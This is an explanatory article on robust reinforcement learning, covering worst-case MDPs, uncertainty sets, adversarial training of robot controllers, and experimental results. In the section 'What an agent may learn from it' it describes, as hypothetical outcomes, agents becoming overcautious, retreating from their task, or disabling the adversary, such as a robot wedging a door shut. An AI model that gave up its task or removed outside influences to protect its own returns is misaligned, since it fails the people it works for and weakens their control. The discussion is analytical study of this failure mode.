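# What reinforcement learning agents learn when trained against an adversary

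## Robust reinforcement learning and the behaviours it may produce

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Robust reinforcement learning trains the agent to do well in the worst environment its designers think possible, rather than the one they think most likely. Designers look for that worst case using an adversary, a real or imagined opponent that picks disturbances or model parameters to lower the agent's reward. Designers use these methods for robots that learn in simulation before they touch real objects, and for planning problems whose odds are estimated from past records.

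### Decisions, policies and value

A shopkeeper decides every evening how many cartons of milk to order for the next day. The usual mathematical model for a series of decisions like this is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has states (the stock on the shelf), actions (the size of the order), transition probabilities (the odds of each stock level tomorrow, given tonight's stock and order), rewards (the day's profit) and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the odds of what comes next depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier stock levels or orders. Stock-keeping was a typical early use of the model in the 1950s (Grand-Clément, 2026, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*).

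A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, such as a shop's rule "order thirty cartons if fewer than five are left". To compare policies, we add up the rewards they bring, counting later rewards for less. The discounted return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is today's reward, r₁ is tomorrow's, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a steady profit of £10 a day gives 10 + 9 + 8.1 + …, which adds up to £100. We can also interpret this γ as a ten per cent chance each day that the shop closes for good.

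The value of a state is the return the agent can expect when it starts there and follows a given policy. A well-stocked shelf has a higher value than an empty one, even before the first customer arrives. By taking value into account, an agent can accept a poor day now for a better position later. An adversary can harm the agent by taking reward away directly or by pushing it into a state of low value.

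All of this assumes that the designer knows the transition probabilities. In practice, the designer has a nominal model, which is the best single estimate of how the environment works and includes no adversary.

### Why one model is not enough

Suppose a shopkeeper buys milk for £1 a carton and sells it for £2, and unsold milk spoils overnight. Ten people want a carton on a quiet day and thirty on a busy day. An order of ten earns £10 on either kind of day. An order of thirty earns £30 on a busy day and loses £10 on a quiet one. The shopkeeper's records show that 80 per cent of days are busy, so the large order earns £22 on average and looks better.

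But the large order is the best policy only for the shopkeeper's model, which may be wrong. The records may come from last summer. If only 40 per cent of days are busy now, the large order earns £6 a day on average, and the shopkeeper would have done better with ten cartons. The wholesale price may also change. At £1.70, the large order averages £1 a day and the small one £3, even if exactly 80 per cent of days are busy.

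Iyengar (2002) wrote in *Robust dynamic programming* that planners normally estimate transition probabilities from historical data, then compute the best policy without accounting for statistical error in the estimates. This can seriously hurt performance because optimal policies are often very sensitive to small changes in those probabilities.

Training a real robot by trial and error is slow and breaks things, so engineers train a policy in a simulator and copy it to the robot. No simulator is exact, and *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists dozens of mismatches. Simulators treat bending parts as rigid and contacts as single points, while friction and mass are hard to measure and change as parts wear. Training makes these mismatches worse than ordinary inaccuracies because it reinforces whatever earns reward in the simulator, and exploiting an error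 in the physics can be an easy way to earn it.

*A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) describes an earlier training setup that gave the rubber pads of a simulated gripper a friction coefficient of 100, which made learning easy. Any grasp that pressed on an object held it, however implausible the grip, and the researchers found this to be a significant source of failure on the real robot. Policies trained from scratch with slippery pads failed to learn at all, so the researchers looked for the lowest friction at which training still worked and settled on 2.

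In *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Morimoto and Doya trained two controllers to swing a simulated pendulum upright and hold it there. The standard controller learned in the usual way, while the robust controller learned against a simulated disturbance chosen to be as harmful as possible. The pendulum weighed 1 kg and had a friction coefficient of 0.01. When Morimoto and Doya then raised the weight to 3 kg and the friction coefficient to 0.3, the robust controller could still swing the pendulum up, but the standard one could not. On the original pendulum, the standard controller needed fewer swings. Robust training therefore helped when the pendulum differed from the one used in training, but made performance somewhat worse when it was the same. This is only one altered pendulum in one simulation, so it is little evidence of how often robust training helps.

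### Why designers optimise for the worst case

The obvious way to handle an uncertain model is to train the agent on many models at once. In domain randomization, engineers vary properties such as friction, mass and lighting from run to run and reward the agent for its average performance. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes this as the dominant way of dealing with the gap between simulation and reality. However, the average depends on how likely each environment is assumed to be, so engineers have to choose those probabilities, and a policy that does well on average can still fail badly in a few environments.

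The worst-case approach needs less information. The designer specifies an uncertainty set, which is a set of models that might be true, without assigning them probabilities. If R(π, P) is the return of policy π under model P, the agent looks for the policy that maximises the minimum of R(π, P) over all P in the set. An MDP with this objective is called a robust MDP. The shopkeeper, for example, might believe only that between 40 and 90 per cent of days are busy. The worst case is then £6 a day for the large order and still £10 for the small order, so the robust choice is the small order.

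In exchange, the designer gets a guarantee. If the designer builds the uncertainty set from data using a procedure that captures the true model 95 per cent of the time, then, as Grand-Clément notes, the robust policy will do at least as well as its computed worst case with a probability of at least 95 per cent. The policy that is best for the nominal model has no comparable guarantee. However, the robust policy's guarantee depends on the uncertainty set, and a set wide enough to be safe may contain models that never occur in practice.

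### Three things called an adversary

The literature uses one word for three rather different things.

In the theory, the adversary is the "minimum" in the formula above. It isn't trained and has no body in the simulation. Grand-Clément describes the robust MDP as a game in which the decision-maker picks a policy and an opponent, often named Nature, picks the model in the uncertainty set under which that policy performs worst. In the basic version, Nature chooses a model once and can't change it later.

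The second kind is a neural network that acts inside the simulation while the agent is learning. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) gave such a network control over forces on simulated robots, such as forces on the two feet of a walking figure, and rewarded it when the walker did badly. The reasoning is that a modelling error has the same effect as an unexpected force. For example, if the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the robot experiences a drag that the simulator left out. A policy that can cope with well-aimed forces should then cope with the wrong friction too. Random forces would be a weaker test because, as Morimoto and Doya had pointed out, standard random noise is not correlated over time, whereas the disturbance from a modelling error can be strongly correlated, as when a floor is too slippery at every step.

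The agent and this network, its adversary, play a zero-sum Markov game. At every step, both players see the state and choose an action, and the two actions together determine the probability of each possible next state. If the agent receives a reward r, the adversary receives −r. Without the adversary's choices, the game would be an ordinary MDP.

An agent may also face rivals with their own goals and tools, such as another company's trading program, an opponent in a game, or a person trying to break in. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes work by Gleave and colleagues in which the attacker controls the agent's opponent and trains it against the agent's fixed policy. A rival's goals need not be the exact opposite of the agent's. A competing shop, for example, wants its own profit, and the other shop's loss is at most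 a means to it.

The worst-case model and the disturbing network represent uncertainty about the environment. Xu and colleagues observe that many robust methods use attacks to mimic uncertainties that arise without any attacker. A rival may look for a robot's weak points and respond when the robot improves, but friction does neither. An agent that stops a real opponent from acting has removed a danger, but one that stops a simulated stand-in has achieved nothing, because the friction of the real floor is unchanged.

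### A short history

One root of robust reinforcement learning is robust control, the branch of engineering that designs controllers to stay stable when the machine differs from its model. In 2000, Morimoto and Doya described such robustness as the main subject of control research over the previous twenty years. An older root lies in mathematics and operations research, where Lloyd Shapley introduced a two-player relative of the MDP in 1953 and Satia and Lave published the first paper on robust MDPs in 1973. The modern theory dates from 2005, when Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* appeared in journals (a short version of the latter had come out in 2003). Both papers use the robust Bellman equation, which computes worst-case values one step at a time, and both show that well-chosen uncertainty sets add little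 computation. In the same year, Morimoto and Doya (2005) published the journal version of their work, which brought the opponent from robust control into reinforcement learning as a "disturber". Pinto and colleagues replaced the disturber with a deep neural network in 2017. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) still lists adversarial training among the common ways to make a policy robust.

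### What an agent may learn from it

Worst-case training is meant to make an agent competent under bad conditions, as it did in the pendulum example. It can also have three other results, which are easy to confuse because each raises the agent's worst-case return.

Overcaution means giving up reward under realistic conditions to guard against disturbances that are rare or impossible there. An overcautious walking robot, for example, would shuffle across a dry, level floor with nobody near it. If the 80 per cent estimate was right, the robust shopkeeper forgoes £12 a day. Researchers usually call such a policy "conservative", and Nilim and El Ghaoui warned early on that crude uncertainty sets, such as a separate interval for each probability, can make policies very conservative.

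The other two behaviours depend on leverage, which is how much the adversary's choice can change the agent's return from a given state. Customers have a lot of leverage over the shop if it stocks milk, but little if it stocks tinned soup, which keeps for years. Retreat means moving to, or staying in, states where the adversary has little leverage. The shopkeeper retreats by no longer selling milk. The robot retreats by walking to a corner where pushes can hardly unbalance it and staying there, even though its job is on the other side of the room.

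Disabling the adversary means changing the environment so that the adversary has fewer or weaker options later. For example, the shopkeeper signs a contract with a school that takes thirty cartons every day, which rules out quiet days. An observer would see the robot first do something that doesn't directly advance its task, such as wedging shut the door through which people come in and bump into it, and then work at full speed. Retreat differs in that the agent goes where the adversary's options matter less, without removing any of them. "Retreat" and "disabling the adversary" are descriptive labels used here, not standard terms.

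The milk shop suggests that preparing for the worst can make an agent either timid or inclined to seek control. Suppose the school wants a rebate in return for its standing order. A shopkeeper who trusts the nominal model expects £22 a day without the contract and £30 less the rebate with it, and so will pay up to £8. A worst-case shopkeeper counts on only £10 without the contract, and so will pay up to £20 for the same control over quiet days. If no school makes an offer, the worst-case shopkeeper just orders less milk. If the uncertainty set allows for the school cancelling without notice, the contract doesn't improve the worst case, and the shopkeeper has no reason to pay for it.

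## How planning for the worst model changes the best policy

The milk shop starts fresh every morning, so its owner can find the worst case by looking at a single day. In most planning problems, today's outcome changes what is possible tomorrow, so the harm an adversary can do in one state depends on the values of the states that may follow. A robust planner therefore has to work out the worst case for all the states together.

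### The robust Bellman equation

In an ordinary MDP, the Bellman equation ties the value of each state to the values of its possible successors. If v(s) is the value of state s under the best policy, then

v(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ].

For each action a, we add the immediate reward to the discounted average value of the next state s′, and then take the best action. The robust Bellman equation gives the adversary a move as well:

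v(s) = max over a of min over P in U(s, a) of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ].

U(s, a) is the set of next-state distributions that the designer thinks possible after action a in state s. It often contains every distribution within a chosen distance of the nominal one. After each action, the adversary chooses the distribution in this set that is worst for the agent. Since v(s′) already accounts for the worst case from s′ onwards, looking one step ahead is enough.

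A planner can solve this equation by value iteration:

1. Start with any guess for the values, such as zero for every state.
2. For each state and action, find the distribution in U(s, a) that gives the lowest average of the current values.
3. Discount that average, add the reward, and take the highest result over all actions as the state's new value.
4. Repeat until the values hardly change. The policy is then the action that gives the highest result in each state.

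Grand-Clément proves that each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, 22 rounds are enough to cut the error to a tenth.

### A ledge and a safe path

Suppose a robot can spend each step on a safe path, for a reward of 1, or on a ledge beside it, for a reward of 2. Each time it chooses the ledge, it collects the reward and then falls with probability p. After a fall, it receives no further reward. The discount factor is 0.9.

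Always taking the path is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The value V of always taking the ledge satisfies V = 2 + 0.9(1 − p)V, so V = 2/(0.1 + 0.9p). In the nominal model p is 0.02, so the ledge is worth 16.95 and an ordinary agent takes it. At p = 0.2 the ledge is worth 7.14. The two routes are equally good at p = 0.111.

Now let the adversary raise p to as much as 0.2. Value iteration, starting from zero, goes as follows.

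| Round | Path | Ledge, worst case | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2.80 | 3.44 | 3.44 |
| 3 | 4.10 | 4.48 | 4.48 |
| 4 | 5.03 | 5.22 | 5.22 |
| 5 | 5.70 | 5.76 | 5.76 |
| 6 | 6.18 | 6.15 | 6.18 |

In round 2, for example, the path gives 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.80 and the ledge gives 2 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 3.44. The path overtakes the ledge in round 6 and stays ahead. The value then climbs towards 10 and comes within 0.1 of it after 41 rounds.

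The value after n rounds is also the return that the robot can guarantee itself over n steps. With five steps or fewer to go, the robust robot would take the ledge even at the worst odds, because a fall would forfeit little future reward. It is cautious only when it has more future reward to lose. Raising γ to 0.95 gives future rewards more weight, which lowers the break-even fall probability from 0.111 to 0.053.

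The policy changes abruptly at the threshold. The robust robot behaves exactly like the ordinary one if the adversary can raise p only to 0.11, but avoids the ledge entirely if the limit is 0.12. If p is really 0.02, avoiding the ledge earns the robot 10 instead of 16.95, a loss of 41 per cent. If p is really 0.2, the ordinary robot wrongly takes the ledge and earns 7.14 instead of 10, a loss of 29 per cent. Which mistake matters more depends on how likely each value of p is, which the uncertainty set does not specify.

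### Worst-case planning as a penalty

We can rewrite the ledge calculation so that the adversary disappears. Suppose the robot always takes the ledge, and the adversary adds δ to the nominal fall probability of 0.02. Then

V = 2 + 0.9(0.98 − δ)V = (2 − 0.9δV) + 0.9 × 0.98 × V.

The right-hand side is the ordinary equation for a ledge with a fall probability of 0.02 and a lower reward. The reward is reduced by a penalty of 0.9δV, which is the discount factor times the added fall probability times the value lost in a fall. With δ = 0.18, V is 7.14 and the penalty is 1.16. So the robot values the ledge as if the nominal fall probability were correct but the reward per step were 0.84 instead of 2. The path has no penalty because the adversary can't change anything there.

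A robust planner thus penalizes actions whose outcomes the adversary can make worse. The penalty is large where the adversary can shift probability between successor states that differ widely in value, and zero where all the possible successors are equally good. An agent that could build a barrier might reduce the penalty near the ledge, but this robot can only avoid the ledge.

Kumar, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, give a general version for uncertainty sets that contain everything within a fixed distance of the nominal model. If only the transition probabilities are uncertain, and the adversary can choose them separately for each state and action, the penalty is

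γ × β(s, a) × κ(v),

where β(s, a) is the radius of the set and κ(v) measures how spread out the state values are. If we measure distance by adding up the absolute changes in probability, κ(v) is half the gap between the best and the worst state value. On the ledge, the adversary takes δ from the chance of staying up and adds δ to the chance of falling, a total change of 2δ. A fallen robot has value 0, so half the gap is V/2, and the formula gives 0.9 × 2δ × V/2 = 0.9δV, as before.

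The spread in the formula covers all states, including ones that the agent could not reach in one step, because these sets ignore the rule that probabilities can't be negative. Kumar and colleagues accept that such sets may contain absurd models and make policies needlessly conservative. But if the radius is the same for every state and action, the penalty is also the same everywhere, so every value falls by the same amount and the best policy doesn't change. In this setting, planning for the worst case changes the best policy only if the radius is larger for some states or actions than for others.

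In machine learning, subtracting a penalty from the objective is called regularisation, and researchers have used it for years to make training more stable. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023) proves that regularisation is closely related to robustness. Uncertainty about rewards corresponds to a penalty that depends only on the policy, such as one that discourages always choosing the same action. Uncertainty about transitions adds a penalty that also depends on the values of the states. The paper calls MDPs with both penalties "twice regularized".

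This helps explain why agents trained with ordinary policy penalties often cope well with disturbances they weren't trained for. However, Derman and colleagues conclude that such penalties account for uncertain rewards but not for uncertain dynamics. This distinction may be less clear for methods that reward randomness in the agent's actions. They note that Eysenbach and Levine had linked these methods to robustness against changes in either rewards or dynamics.

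An algorithm given the penalty in advance runs faster because it can skip the adversary's minimisation at every step. *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization* (2022) showed that when the adversary chooses separately for each state and action, a planner can evaluate and improve policies much as in an ordinary MDP with an extra penalty on the reward. According to Kumar and colleagues, the work for one update then grows with the square of the number of states, compared with the fourth power for general-purpose optimisation. In their experiments, this made robust updates about a hundred times faster.

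We can also remove the adversary from the calculation by keeping the rewards and using the worst odds, instead of lowering the rewards and keeping the nominal odds. Grand-Clément shows that, for the standard kinds of uncertainty set, a robust policy is also an ordinary optimal policy for one particular model in the set. The robot on the path behaves like a robot that believes p is 0.2, so an observer could not tell from its behaviour whether it was guarding against a remote possibility or was wrong about the ledge.

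### Why every state can go wrong at once

The robust Bellman equation assumes that the adversary picks the transition probabilities for each state and action separately. Researchers call an uncertainty set that allows this sa-rectangular, because in a rectangle the choice of one coordinate doesn't limit the other. Under a weaker assumption, s-rectangularity, the adversary still picks separately for each state, but its picks for different actions in the same state may depend on one another.

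Rectangularity makes the problem solvable by giving the adversary's choices the same form as the agent's. Grand-Clément points out that an agent's policy is a separate choice for every state. When the adversary also chooses separately for every state, finding the worst model for a given policy is another MDP, which the usual algorithms can solve. Its actions are transition probabilities, and its rewards are the agent's rewards with the sign reversed.

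Without rectangularity, even finding the worst case of a fixed policy can be NP-hard, so computer scientists don't expect a fast general method to exist. Grand-Clément gives a proof in which the agent has no decisions to make. Only the starting state pays a reward, and the adversary designs the route through a given network. Its choices at different states are linked because the probabilities of moving into each state must add up to 1, just as the probabilities of moving out do. The adversary tries to keep the agent away from the start for as long as possible, and the best possible route is a tour that visits every other state once before returning. Anyone who could always compute the worst case could therefore also tell whether a network contains such a tour, which is a classic hard problem.

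A drawback of rectangular sets is that they allow combinations of misfortunes that could never occur together. Suppose the ledge zigzags, so that the robot is on an east-facing stretch at one step and a west-facing stretch at the next. A prevailing wind, from the east or from the west, raises the fall probability to 0.15 on the side it hits and leaves it at 0.02 on the other. Whichever way the wind blows, the ledge is worth at least 10.85, which is more than the path is worth. But a rectangular set that contains both winds also contains a model with a fall probability of 0.15 on both sides. The ledge is worth only 8.51 in that model, so the robust robot takes the path, even though the wind can't blow from both directions at once.

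This pessimism would be justified if the wind could change direction at every step to follow the robot. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, show that when value iteration and related methods work, an adversary that can change the model over time does no more harm than one that must choose a model once and keep it. So a designer who uses a rectangular set has in effect planned for an adversary that can keep changing the model, even if the real uncertainty is about something passive, such as friction.

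### Can a planner link the states?

Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, tried to avoid the impossible combinations. In many problems, the same few causes affect many states, as when a patient's genes influence how a disease develops at every stage. Goyal and Grand-Clement's model has r factors, each a probability distribution over next states. For each state and action, the transition probabilities are an average of these factors with fixed weights. The adversary may alter only the factors, and changing one changes the transition probabilities in every state that uses it. The resulting sets of transition probabilities are called r-rectangular because the adversary chooses each of the r factors separately.

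They tested the idea on two small planning problems. In one, a machine wears out over eight stages, and the planner decides when to repair it. In the other, a doctor chooses a low, medium or high dose for a patient who moves between five states of health and may die. For each problem, they computed one policy robust to a factor-based set of models and another robust to an s-rectangular set. They tested each policy on the nominal model, on the worst model in its own set, and on 10,000 randomly drawn models. The table gives the results when any single probability or factor entry could be off by up to 0.09. Scores are scaled so that the ordinary optimal policy earns 100 if the nominal model is right.

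| Problem and uncertainty set | Nominal model | Worst case in own set | Random models, linked errors | Random models, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, factor-based | 100.00 | 90.04 | 99.86 | 97.55 |
| Machine, s-rectangular | 97.81 | 86.62 | 97.69 | 95.79 |
| Patient, factor-based | 92.92 | 36.56 | 91.26 | 73.77 |
| Patient, s-rectangular | 89.56 | 38.69 | 87.26 | 64.94 |

The factor-based policy did better on the nominal model and on both kinds of random model. For the machine, it was identical to the ordinary policy. The s-rectangular policy for the machine lost 2.19 points on the nominal model and raised the worst case by only 1.16, from 85.46 to 86.62.

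The results for the patient problem are less one-sided. The ordinary policy's worst case was very poor, at 31.51 in the s-rectangular set and 35.63 in the factor-based one. The s-rectangular policy lost 10.44 points on the nominal model and improved its worst case by 7.18. The factor-based policy lost 7.08 points and improved its worst case by only 0.93, which looks like a poor trade-off. The two worst-case scores can't be compared directly because each refers to a different set of models. Random models are also an easier test than an adversary, and there is no particular reason to expect a policy designed for the worst case to do well on them.

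Grand-Clément and colleagues later proved that if rewards don't depend on the next state, as in both of these problems, a factor-based set gives every policy the same worst case as a larger, rectangular set built from it. A factor that leads to low-valued states is bad for every state that uses it, so the adversary can make each factor as bad as possible without helping any state. Goyal and Grand-Clement had taken their results as evidence that linking the states makes planning less conservative, but the advantage of their factor-based policy must instead come from the size and shape of the set they chose. A designer could get the same advantage from a suitable rectangular set.

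The wind on the zigzag ledge is different, because a wind that harms the robot on one side is harmless on the other. Links like that cause trouble because the Bellman equation finds the worst odds for each state separately. Grand-Clément and colleagues show that it gives the right answer only if a single model in the set can be the worst for all states at once, which they call the simultaneous solvability property. Only s-rectangular and sa-rectangular sets have this property whatever the rewards are, apart from extra models that never affect the worst case. If rewards don't depend on the next state, some other sets qualify, including the factor-based ones, but each gives the same worst cases as some rectangular set.

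The feature that makes rectangular sets too pessimistic also makes them tractable. A designer who wants to rule out the two-way wind has to give up the robust Bellman equation in its usual form, though Grand-Clément and colleagues mention approximation methods and algorithms for particular kinds of set. Most robust planners still use rectangular sets, and some of the caution they produce comes from this mathematical convenience rather than the designer's beliefs about the world.

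### When the best policy has to be random

In an ordinary MDP, some policy that always takes the same action in the same state is at least as good as any other, so the agent never needs to randomize. This remains true for sa-rectangular sets, where the adversary can choose the worst case for each action separately. Randomizing between two actions then gives only an average of their worst cases, so the agent does at least as well by always taking the one with the better worst case.

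The agent may need to randomise when harming one action forces the adversary to spare another. An example from Grand-Clément amounts to a room with two doors. The adversary picks a number p, and the first door opens with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p. If the agent's chosen door stays shut, it can try again at the next step. Beyond either door, the agent earns 1 per step forever, and going through the second door brings a bonus of 1. The discount factor is ½. If the agent always tries the same door, the adversary can keep that door shut, and the agent gets nothing. If it tries the first door with probability √3 − 1 (about 73 per cent), it guarantees itself about 0.85 whatever the adversary does. With an sa-rectangular set, the adversary could keep both doors shut, and randomising would not help.

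The penalty formula leads to the same conclusion. For s-rectangular sets, Kumar and colleagues find that the penalty also depends on how concentrated the policy is on a few actions. If we measure straight-line distance, splitting evenly between two actions cuts the penalty by 29 per cent compared with always taking one of them. The agent therefore gains by mixing actions of nearly equal value, but not by mixing in a much worse one.

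Randomising protects an agent against a choice it can't discover, but when the agent can discover the choice, remembering it can work better. Suppose one of two doors always leads to a room with a reward of 1 and the other to an empty room, and the agent returns to the doors after each visit. The adversary decides once which door is the good one. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that picks a door at random on every visit earns 2.37 on average, while one that picks at random the first time and then remembers what it found earns 4.29. But if the adversary may also choose any odds in between, it can give both doors an even chance of leading to the reward, and memory no longer helps. This is why the standard theory of s-rectangular sets requires them to be convex, meaning that they contain every blend of the models in them. The best policy then needs no memory, though it may still need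 to randomise.

Random policies can be hard to interpret and implement, as Goyal and Grand-Clément note, and the s-rectangular policy was random in all of their machine experiments. Grand-Clément gives the example of medicine, where a doctor would have to explain why two patients in the same condition received different treatments. The coin toss also protects the agent only if the adversary commits before the toss. If the adversary sees which door the agent has chosen before deciding which one to lock, the sa-rectangular case applies again.

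## How an agent and its adversary are trained together

Value iteration works through a list of every state, which is practical for a ledge and a path but not for a walking robot. In Pinto and colleagues' experiments, the state of a simulated two-legged walker is 17 numbers for its joint angles and speeds, each of which can take any value in a range. For problems this large, engineers train a second neural network to act as the adversary instead of searching exactly for the worst case. Much of the later work starts from Pinto and colleagues' version, robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL).

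### Taking turns to learn

Both networks receive the full state at every step. The agent controls the motors, while the adversary sets the direction and size of forces at points the designers chose in advance.

| Simulated body | Where the adversary pushes |
|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum, a pole balanced on a cart | Centre of the pole |
| HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner | Torso and both feet |
| Swimmer, three links in a thick fluid | Centre of the body |
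| Hopper, a single leg | Foot |
| Walker2d, a two-legged walker | Both feet |

Designers can target the agent's known weak spots by choosing where the adversary pushes. Pinto and colleagues compare having both networks share the same controls to a learner driver and an instructor fighting over a dual-control car. A simulated adversary could also do things no agent can, such as suddenly changing the friction of the floor, but in these experiments it only pushed.

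Training goes as follows:

1. Give both networks random parameters.
2. Hold the adversary fixed. Run the simulation many times and adjust the agent to increase its reward. Repeat this for a set number of rounds.
3. Hold the agent fixed and train the adversary in the same way, with the sign of the reward reversed.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop when the policies settle down.

While one network stays fixed, the other faces an ordinary MDP. For the agent, the adversary's pushes are part of the physics, so any standard learning algorithm will work. Pinto and colleagues used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how far a policy can move in one update. They hoped that training the networks in turns would bring them close to an equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own policy. Computing the equilibrium directly would have been far too slow. The adversary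 has to keep learning because an agent that always met the same pattern of pushes might learn to handle only that pattern.

The designer sets the adversary's strength by capping the force it can apply. With a cap of zero, RARL becomes ordinary training. Raising the cap concentrates training on worse outcomes, as enlarging the uncertainty set does in a robust MDP. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the agent from doing its task.

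### Fifty runs per task

Reinforcement learning runs that start from different random parameters can end with very different policies. On Walker2d, only a small fraction of ordinary runs produce stable walking. Pinto and colleagues therefore trained 50 policies per task with RARL and another 50 with TRPO alone. They first tested all the policies without an adversary. RARL had the higher average return on every task except InvertedPendulum, which was easy enough for both methods. On Hopper, RARL's results also varied much less from run to run.

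The returns of the best policy from each method were closer:

| Task | Ordinary training | RARL |
|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 1000 | 1000 |
| HalfCheetah | 5093 | 5444 |
| Walker2d | 5418 | 5854 |
| Hopper | 3614 | 3590 |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 |

RARL's best policy earned 7 per cent more reward than ordinary training's on HalfCheetah and 8 per cent more on Walker2d, but about 1 per cent less on Hopper and Swimmer. An exact planner could not gain from an adversary in this way, because its ordinary policy is already the best one for the nominal model. The gains therefore show that ordinary training had not found the best policy, and that an adversary can improve the search for it.

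Pinto and colleagues then tested the trained policies on simulated bodies with different torso masses. During training, the torso mass was 6.36 for HalfCheetah and 3.53 for Hopper and Walker2d. In a separate test, they varied the friction of the floor. The RARL policies kept more of their reward than the ordinary policies in both tests, and the ordinary policies lost a lot when the friction differed from training. When mass and friction changed together, on Hopper and HalfCheetah, the RARL policies did better for most combinations.

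This is good evidence for the idea behind the method, because the adversary had never altered mass or friction, yet practice against its pushes carried over to errors in the model. However, the experiments compared the method only with training without disturbances, so they can't show whether random pushes would have worked as well.

### What the adversary learned to do

On InvertedPendulum, the adversary's behaviour depends on how the cart is moving. When the cart is still and the pole is already leaning, the adversary pushes the pole further over. When the cart is moving fast and the pole is upright, the adversary pushes in the direction of travel. The pole then falls unless the cart speeds up further, which may take it off the end of its track. Pushing against the motion would do less harm, because the agent could slow down.

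The adversary on Hopper also times its forces. While the foot is in the air, the adversary pushes horizontally against the direction of travel. When the foot touches the ground, the adversary counteracts gravity, which reduces friction just when the leg needs grip.

Pinto and colleagues describe the agent almost entirely through its returns. They don't report whether the walker crouches, takes shorter steps or slows down after adversarial training. A higher return on Walker2d could come from walking faster or from falling less often, and readers can't tell which from the score. The best-known experiment in this field is therefore evidence that agents trained against an adversary are more robust, but it is little evidence of how they behave.

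### Disturbing the agent's own actions

An adversary can also interfere with the agent's commands instead of pushing its body. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) defines two versions of this game, each with a number α between 0 and 1 that sets the adversary's strength.

In the first version, the adversary takes over with probability α at each step and carries out its own action, which resembles a sudden shove. In the second, the machine carries out a blend of the two actions, (1 − α) times the agent's plus α times the adversary's. If α is 0.1 and the agent commands full power forwards (+1) while the adversary commands full power backwards (−1), the motor receives 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. This resembles a constant drag, as when a robot is heavier than its model.

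The takeover version has a simple Bellman equation, which Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, give for tasks with a fixed number of steps. Let Q(s, a) be the worst-case return after action a in state s. Then

V(s) = (1 − α) max Q(s, a) + α min Q(s, a),

where the maximum and the minimum both run over the actions available in s. We can rewrite the right-hand side as

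max Q(s, a) − α [max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)].

The penalty is therefore α times the gap in value between the agent's best and worst actions. If the best action in a state is worth 10 and the worst sends the robot over an edge for a return of 0, the penalty at α = 0.1 is 1. In the middle of a wide floor, where a single wrong step barely lowers the return, the penalty is close to zero. The adversary has more influence in states where the agent's own motors could do more damage.

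Tessler and colleagues prove that the takeover game is a robust MDP with a rectangular uncertainty set, and that its best policy never needs to randomise. The best policy in the blended game may need to randomise. In both games, α defines the uncertainty set, so the designer doesn't have to list possible models. But the method covers only disturbances that the agent's own actuators could produce.

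For the experiments, they added an adversary to DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions. They tried five values of α from 0.01 to 0.2 on Hopper and trained five policies per setting. They then removed the adversary and tested each policy over 100 runs with body masses not used in training. The takeover version did best with α between 0.1 and 0.15 and worse outside that range. The blended version often did well too, but its results showed no clear relation to α and could change radically with small changes in the settings.

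With the settings chosen on Hopper, both versions beat ordinary DDPG on most other tasks, even without disturbances. Part of the reason is that the adversary makes the agent explore. Learning algorithms usually add random noise to the agent so that it tries unfamiliar actions. The takeover version beat the ordinary agent without this noise, because the adversary's interruptions took its agent to unfamiliar states. When Tessler and colleagues let the agent collect its experience undisturbed and used the adversary only when updating the policy, the takeover version lost its advantage. The blended version kept most of its advantage, so the changed objective itself seems to have helped in that case.

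On InvertedPendulum, the takeover version did clearly worse than ordinary training. Tessler and colleagues suggest that settings tuned on Hopper may not suit a pendulum, or that an adversary taking control one time in ten may make balancing impossible to learn.

In *Taming the Adversary*, Lee and Lee (2026) found the same weakness with 20 random seeds per method and the same α of 0.1. They scored each policy by a penalty that grows as the pole tilts or the cart drifts, so lower is better. At test time, they removed the adversary and either applied no force, applied a steady sideways push, or changed the masses of the pole and the cart.

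| Training method | No disturbance | Steady push of 6 | Worst masses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
| Random masses | 0.78 | 53.59 | 11.78 |
| Random pushes | 1.45 | 41.01 | 39.23 |
| RARL | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |
| Takeover | 4.24 | 43.33 | 20.28 |
| Blended | 8.17 | 34.66 | 28.73 |

Without a disturbance, the takeover policy's cost was 7 times the ordinary policy's, and the blended policy's was 13 times. Neither did better than the ordinary policy under the push or with the worst masses. RARL made almost no difference here. Training on random masses gave the best result when the masses changed, as we might expect, since the training range included the test masses.

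Lee and Lee also made the comparison that was missing in 2017, training one group of policies with random pushes and no adversary. They used a harder task, a double pendulum whose run ends when it falls. Random pushes gave the lowest cost of the six existing methods tested for steady pushes of up to 2 and for eight of nine combinations of masses. RARL did best of the six only under stronger pushes. Lee and Lee's own method, which gives the adversary less reason to use large forces, beat random pushes at every force level. A learned adversary can therefore improve on random pushes in this task, but much of the benefit comes from training with any disturbance at all.

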